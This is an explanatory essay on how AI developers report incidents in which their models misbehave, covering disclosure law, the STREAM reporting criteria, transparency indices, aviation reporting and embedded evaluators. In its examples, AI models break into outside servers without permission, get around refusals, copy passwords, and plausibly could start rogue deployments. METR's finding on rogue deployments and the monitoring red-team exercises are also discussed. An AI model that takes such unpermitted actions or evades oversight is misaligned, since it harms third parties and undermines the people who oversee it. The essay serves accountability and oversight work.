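Suppose a large developer posts this sentence on its website: "A configuration issue during routine testing allowed limited external network activity, which we have resolved." Its records show that a model broke into a software supplier's network, stayed for three days, and copied source code and passwords. Staff saw the first alert a week before they stopped the test. The supplier lost some business, but nobody was hurt.

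| Law | Could officials challenge the sentence? | What they would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if it concerns catastrophic risk | The sentence was materially misleading about such a risk or its management, and was not both honest and reasonable |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, for a statement made from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, once its ban applies | Much the same as in California |
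| EU AI Act | Only if the developer gives the same account in reply to a formal request | The answer was incorrect, incomplete or misleading, through negligence or intent |
| US consumer-protection law | Yes, if consumers would rely on it | It was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices |

In California, the attorney general would find it hardest to link the sentence to a catastrophe. The break-in was an unsupervised cyberattack, but the damage was far below $1 billion. The attorney general would need evidence that the same behaviour created a foreseeable risk of a catastrophe, for example because the developer was about to give the model access to hospitals or power companies. The developer would reply that it had described one contained incident and made no claim about catastrophic risk. The developer would not have broken the reporting rule, because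 nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived the developer.

If the link held, the developer would struggle to defend the word "limited" as reasonable, because staff knew about the three days and the passwords. "Configuration issue" is safer because it is true, but a court could still find that it misled readers by leaving out what the model did.

The FTC would have to show that the sentence was likely to mislead customers about how the model behaves, and that this would affect whether they bought the model or what they let it do. It wouldn't need to mention catastrophe. Its case would be strong if the developer sold the same model as an agent for company networks. The case would be much weaker if the model was a research model that nobody could buy, or if the developer had sent the sentence privately to a government agency, as OpenAI did with its email to Services Australia.

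The European Commission would have the easiest case, but only if it had asked what the model accessed and for how long. If the developer answered with this sentence, the answer would be incomplete because it leaves out the passwords and dates. The Commission would not have to prove a catastrophic risk or a misled customer, though the developer could still dispute whether the AI Act covered the test. If the developer were listed in the United States, its shareholders or the SEC could also sue, provided that the omitted facts were material to investors.

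In every case, officials would need the developer's internal records, because they can't tell from the sentence alone that it is misleading. A subpoena helps only once someone suspects a problem. SB 53 therefore forbids developers from punishing employees responsible for handling critical safety risks for telling the attorney general about a violation they have reasonable cause to believe occurred. An engineer who had seen the logs and then read the post could report how the two differ.

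## What would a report contain that an official could act on?

A developer that plainly describes its model's break-in also supplies evidence to anyone who wants to sue over it. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawyer who expects a similar case will prefer "a model may have interacted with some files" to "our model broke in and copied files".

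Lawyers also affect who sees the findings. Companies often have lawyers run an investigation because legal privilege lets them keep the lawyers' advice, and what staff tell the lawyers, secret from courts and opponents. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a company can't make a log secret by sending it to its lawyers. In most US courts, a company that shows a privileged analysis to a regulator may later have to show it to people who sue, so it has a reason to keep its most careful account from officials.

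Developers also have better reasons for caution. Early findings may be wrong, and a detailed account may help attackers or competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes Anthropic and OpenAI as worried that outside evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals.

| Reason for caution | What a developer can fairly keep back | For how long | What it should still disclose |
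|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Opinions about legal fault, such as "we were negligent" | Until the case ends | What the model did, and when |
| Legal privilege | Lawyers' advice and what staff told them | Indefinitely | The logs and other facts |
| Unfinished investigation | Conclusions about cause, motive and total scale | Until staff have checked them | The break-in, and anything the victim needs for its own protection |
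| Competition | Training methods, from the public | While they remain valuable | The same details, to a reviewer under a duty of secrecy, if a safety claim depends on them |
| Help to attackers | How to exploit a flaw or make a weapon | Until the owner repairs the flaw; for weapons, indefinitely | The flaw's effects, to the public; the full method, to the system's owner |

Fear of lawsuits is the weakest reason for a developer to keep facts from a victim. The victim may suffer more harm while it waits for those facts, which can also increase what the developer eventually owes.

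### STREAM, a checklist for test results

The most detailed standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, covers only tests that measure chemical and biological abilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. It sets out what a developer's system card should say about such a test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Version 1 has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test, because some depend on whether people or a model graded the answers and whether the developer compared the tested model with people. A reviewer gives the system card one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion.

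| Part of STREAM | What the developer reports | What an official can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The threat behind each test; which scores would rule the danger in or out; a sample question and answer | Whether the test has much to do with the danger |
| Test construction (9) | The number and type of questions; who or what graded the answers, and how | Whether to trust the score |
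| Elicitation (3) | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on, and the prompts and tools | Whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak effort |
| Model performance (3) | Typical or best scores, the margin of error, and results under other conditions | How much of the result could be luck |
| Baseline (5) | How well people did, who they were and how long they had, or why there is no such comparison | What the score means in practice |
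| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion, what would have overturned it, a forecast, the time staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements | How firm the verdict is, and how soon it may change |

McCaslin and colleagues supply sample wording for each criterion. In one example, a fictional developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skill, while a higher score would be only minor evidence that it has the skill. An official can then check the developer's conclusion against the score, and the developer can't change the threshold afterwards unnoticed. OpenAI's canary thresholds for GPT-5.3-Codex did something similar for cybersecurity.

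A developer can omit dangerous details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes that body's statement about them.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) graded the reports for three models from spring 2025, which predate the standard. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria on its best-documented test. Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19, and OpenAI's on o3 met 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one company, so most of the standard is feasible. None of the reports gave a sample question, full details of elicitation, or the results that would have changed its conclusion.

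Details missing from a report can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, which suggests that o3 was no more capable. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single answer. When the test's maker, SecureBio, required the models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version didn't show this improvement, but OpenAI wasn't concealing it, because SecureBio published its method only after OpenAI's report.

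Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. The comparison favors Gemini on the virology test, because the experts answered a harder version.

STREAM says little about wording. Graders check whether the information appears in the report, so a developer could earn full marks for a model card that opens with "no significant uplift" and discloses the tiny sample size 60 pages later. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that a developer can meet the standard with a badly flawed test, and that nobody should use the score to judge whether a model is safe. Version 1 covers neither uplift trials nor incident reports.

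### Two indices of openness and safety

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues), which seems to be the latest edition, covers much more ground. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the data and computing power behind a model to its effects on the economy. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven that averaged 36.

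The fall in the average probably overstates the decline, because Wan and colleagues changed many indicators and added companies. But they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing things they disclosed before. Companies generally published their risk tests, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so outsiders couldn't tell how much a model had memorised.

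The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades safety practices as well as openness. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, asked seven experts to grade nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators. Overall, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and three companies received an F. For information sharing, which includes reporting serious incidents, Anthropic received a B+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B−.

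These grades don't show how honestly a company describes an incident. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, about seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. It also acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. One indicator in the same category is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, which measures its policy position more than its candour.

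An official can learn from a high score on either index that a company publishes a lot, but not whether "limited access" is a fair description of an incident.

### Early reports, corrections and confidential annexes

Air-crash investigators publish before they know the cause. Under international rules, they normally issue a preliminary report of the facts so far within 30 days of a serious accident, and a final report much later. An AI developer could publish a preliminary report within days and date each correction.

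Outside reviewers can help keep such corrections visible. When Anthropic revised its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions, with an appendix on how its reviews differed. Many people read only the first version of a report, which is a drawback of publishing early. A developer can reduce this problem by leaving theories about motive, such as OpenAI's "hyperfocused", out of that version.

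A confidential annex can give officials details that the public version leaves out, such as the method of a break-in or the training that encouraged it. METR tried a similar division between public and private reports for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public report, according to METR's post about the project.

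METR concluded that the companies' internal agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without their developer's permission, though not ones that would be very hard to stop. Four companies allowed this unflattering conclusion about agents they were using months before the Hugging Face attack.

The drawback of an annex is that the public has to trust whoever reads it. An agency without specialists may miss the important page, and officials who find it may not be free to discuss it. Outsiders had to trust the White House in the same way when it reviewed Astra privately.

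### What aviation offers people who report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

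The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975 but soon concluded that pilots would hesitate to confess to an agency that could fine them or suspend their licences, so NASA has received the reports since 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong. NASA's analysts may ask for more detail. They then remove the names, add the report to a public database and send out warnings. The system has collected more than two million reports.

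The FAA can't use a report to punish the person who filed it unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the agency learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation. But it waives the penalty if the violation was inadvertent, the person reported it within ten days, and they had no other violation in the past five years. The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or incompetence.

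The FAA normally waives the fine if an airline promptly discloses an unintentional violation before the agency discovers it, stops it at once and fixes the cause. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, then kept flying them for about a week with an FAA supervisor's knowledge. The FAA later sought a fine of $10.2 million. Leniency can allow a violation to continue if nobody checks that the company has fixed the problem.

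Australia plans some protection for AI developers that report promptly. The aviation rules suggest protecting them only from penalties for unintentional failures, so that victims can still claim for their losses. Reports of near misses deserve the most protection, because officials may never hear about them otherwise. NASA's method of removing names from reports would work less well for AI, since so few companies build the most capable models that the details of an incident would often identify the developer.

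Employees also need protection like that of pilots, whose reports go to an organisation that can't fire them. OpenAI fired three employees in October, and two of them believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI said they had violated its policies on sensitive information. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, staff who share Balesni's belief will probably report less.

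### Outside reviewers, and evaluators inside the company

An outside reviewer with access to the underlying data can catch errors that readers of a report cannot. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" in a survey of some of its staff about their use of its models. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, partly because of evidence that emerged after the report, but judged the report's own evidence inadequate to show this. An official who heard only that METR agreed with the conclusion would have missed most of the criticism.

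Review before publication would have delayed the February report until May. Officials can accept that delay for a routine risk assessment, but the victim of a break-in needs the information sooner.

Embedded evaluators could shorten the wait because they would already be working inside the company. In September, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic's embedded evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. As of 5 October, according to Reuters' sources, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Three days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. A right of approval is a form of editorial control,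 so Anthropic's terms for new evaluators fall short of Amodei's promise.

Anthropic gave METR employee-level access in October. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell welcomed the step but objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Faculty, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic is paying for Faculty's work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this arrangement with an open letter in which evaluators argued against other significant business ties with the companies they assess. METR depends less on money from the companies it assesses, having raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

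On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

| Organisation | What it will examine at OpenAI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what staff say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
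| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; can't publish results about models that are only in internal use |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics have focused on evaluators' access to OpenAI's staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seem free to talk to staff. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI chooses which staff some evaluators can speak to. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that evaluators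 can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but noted that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The four projects, as described, also do not include comparing the company's incident reports with its logs.

Apollo's terms let OpenAI ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions, and can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something an employee said. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its findings as essential. It lets readers distinguish a thorough search that found nothing from one the company blocked.

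Some evidence suggests that working inside a company helps outside evaluators. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and another spent three weeks on OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR says both exercises found new weaknesses. But the tests still have limits, even with this access. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research called it "very difficult" to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings tested.

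### One notice, rewritten

Suppose a developer's model has broken into a housing agency's server, and the developer drafts this notice:

> During a routine review of past model activity, we found a potential vulnerability in one of your public-facing services. A research model may have interacted with a limited number of non-public files. We have no evidence that personal information was accessed. We have resolved the issue on our side and recommend that your team look into it.

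The agency could act much faster on this version:

> Please change the password to your tenant database today. One of our AI models broke into your rent-statistics server on 3 March. We had asked it to find published rent figures. When your site refused some of its requests, it got around the refusals, ran commands on the server and copied 212 files, one of which contains the password. The model had no permission to do this. Our monitoring system raised an alert on 4 March, but an employee closed it without reading the full log. Another team found the log on 20 March and confirmed this morning, 21 March, that the server was yours. We have read the whole log and found no attempt to use the password, but we have not yet checked 40 later runs in which our models could have seen it. We cannot see your systems, so we do not know whether anyone else has used the same flaw. Please take the server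 offline, save its logs from 3 March onwards before your system deletes them, and look for unfamiliar logins to the database. Within an hour we will send your security team a description of the flaw and a proposed repair through a secure channel. This report is preliminary. We will check the 40 runs by 6 p.m. tomorrow and write to you then, whatever we find, marking any corrections. Our duty officer is available day and night at the number below.

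The new version opens with the most urgent task because a duty officer may read only one line before deciding whether to wake someone. The original had no deadline, only a request that the agency "look into" a vulnerability. Its staff would probably have started by checking whether the flaw was real, as staff at Services Australia did.

The revised version uses "broke into" instead of "identified a potential vulnerability" and makes the model the subject of the sentence. It includes the original task and the refusals so that an official can judge the model's conduct as well as the harm.

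The log records the copying, so "may have interacted with" expressed a doubt that the developer didn't have. The developer was unsure about the 40 unchecked runs and about other intruders, so the new version places the uncertainty there. It also replaces "a limited number" with 212 and gives the password file its own sentence, because that file matters more than the other 211 together.

"No evidence that personal information was accessed" may have been true, but the original didn't mention that the model had copied a password to a database full of personal information. The new version states what the developer searched, what it found and what it hasn't searched yet. It also drops "resolved on our side", because the stolen password still works.

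The company's lawyers would object most to the sentence about the closed alert. The agency can change its password without knowing about the alert, so the developer could reasonably leave that sentence out for a few days while it interviews the employee. It should then add the sentence, because a regulator needs to know that the monitoring worked and a person dismissed the warning, a problem that better monitoring wouldn't fix. The agency needs the other dates immediately because they show that the password has been exposed for 18 days.

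Neither version explains how the model got past the refusals, because the security team will receive that separately and many people may forward the email. The developer should also telephone the agency, since an email can sit unread. In a public version, the developer could leave out the agency's name and the password until the agency has changed the password and repaired the server, then add them in a dated update.
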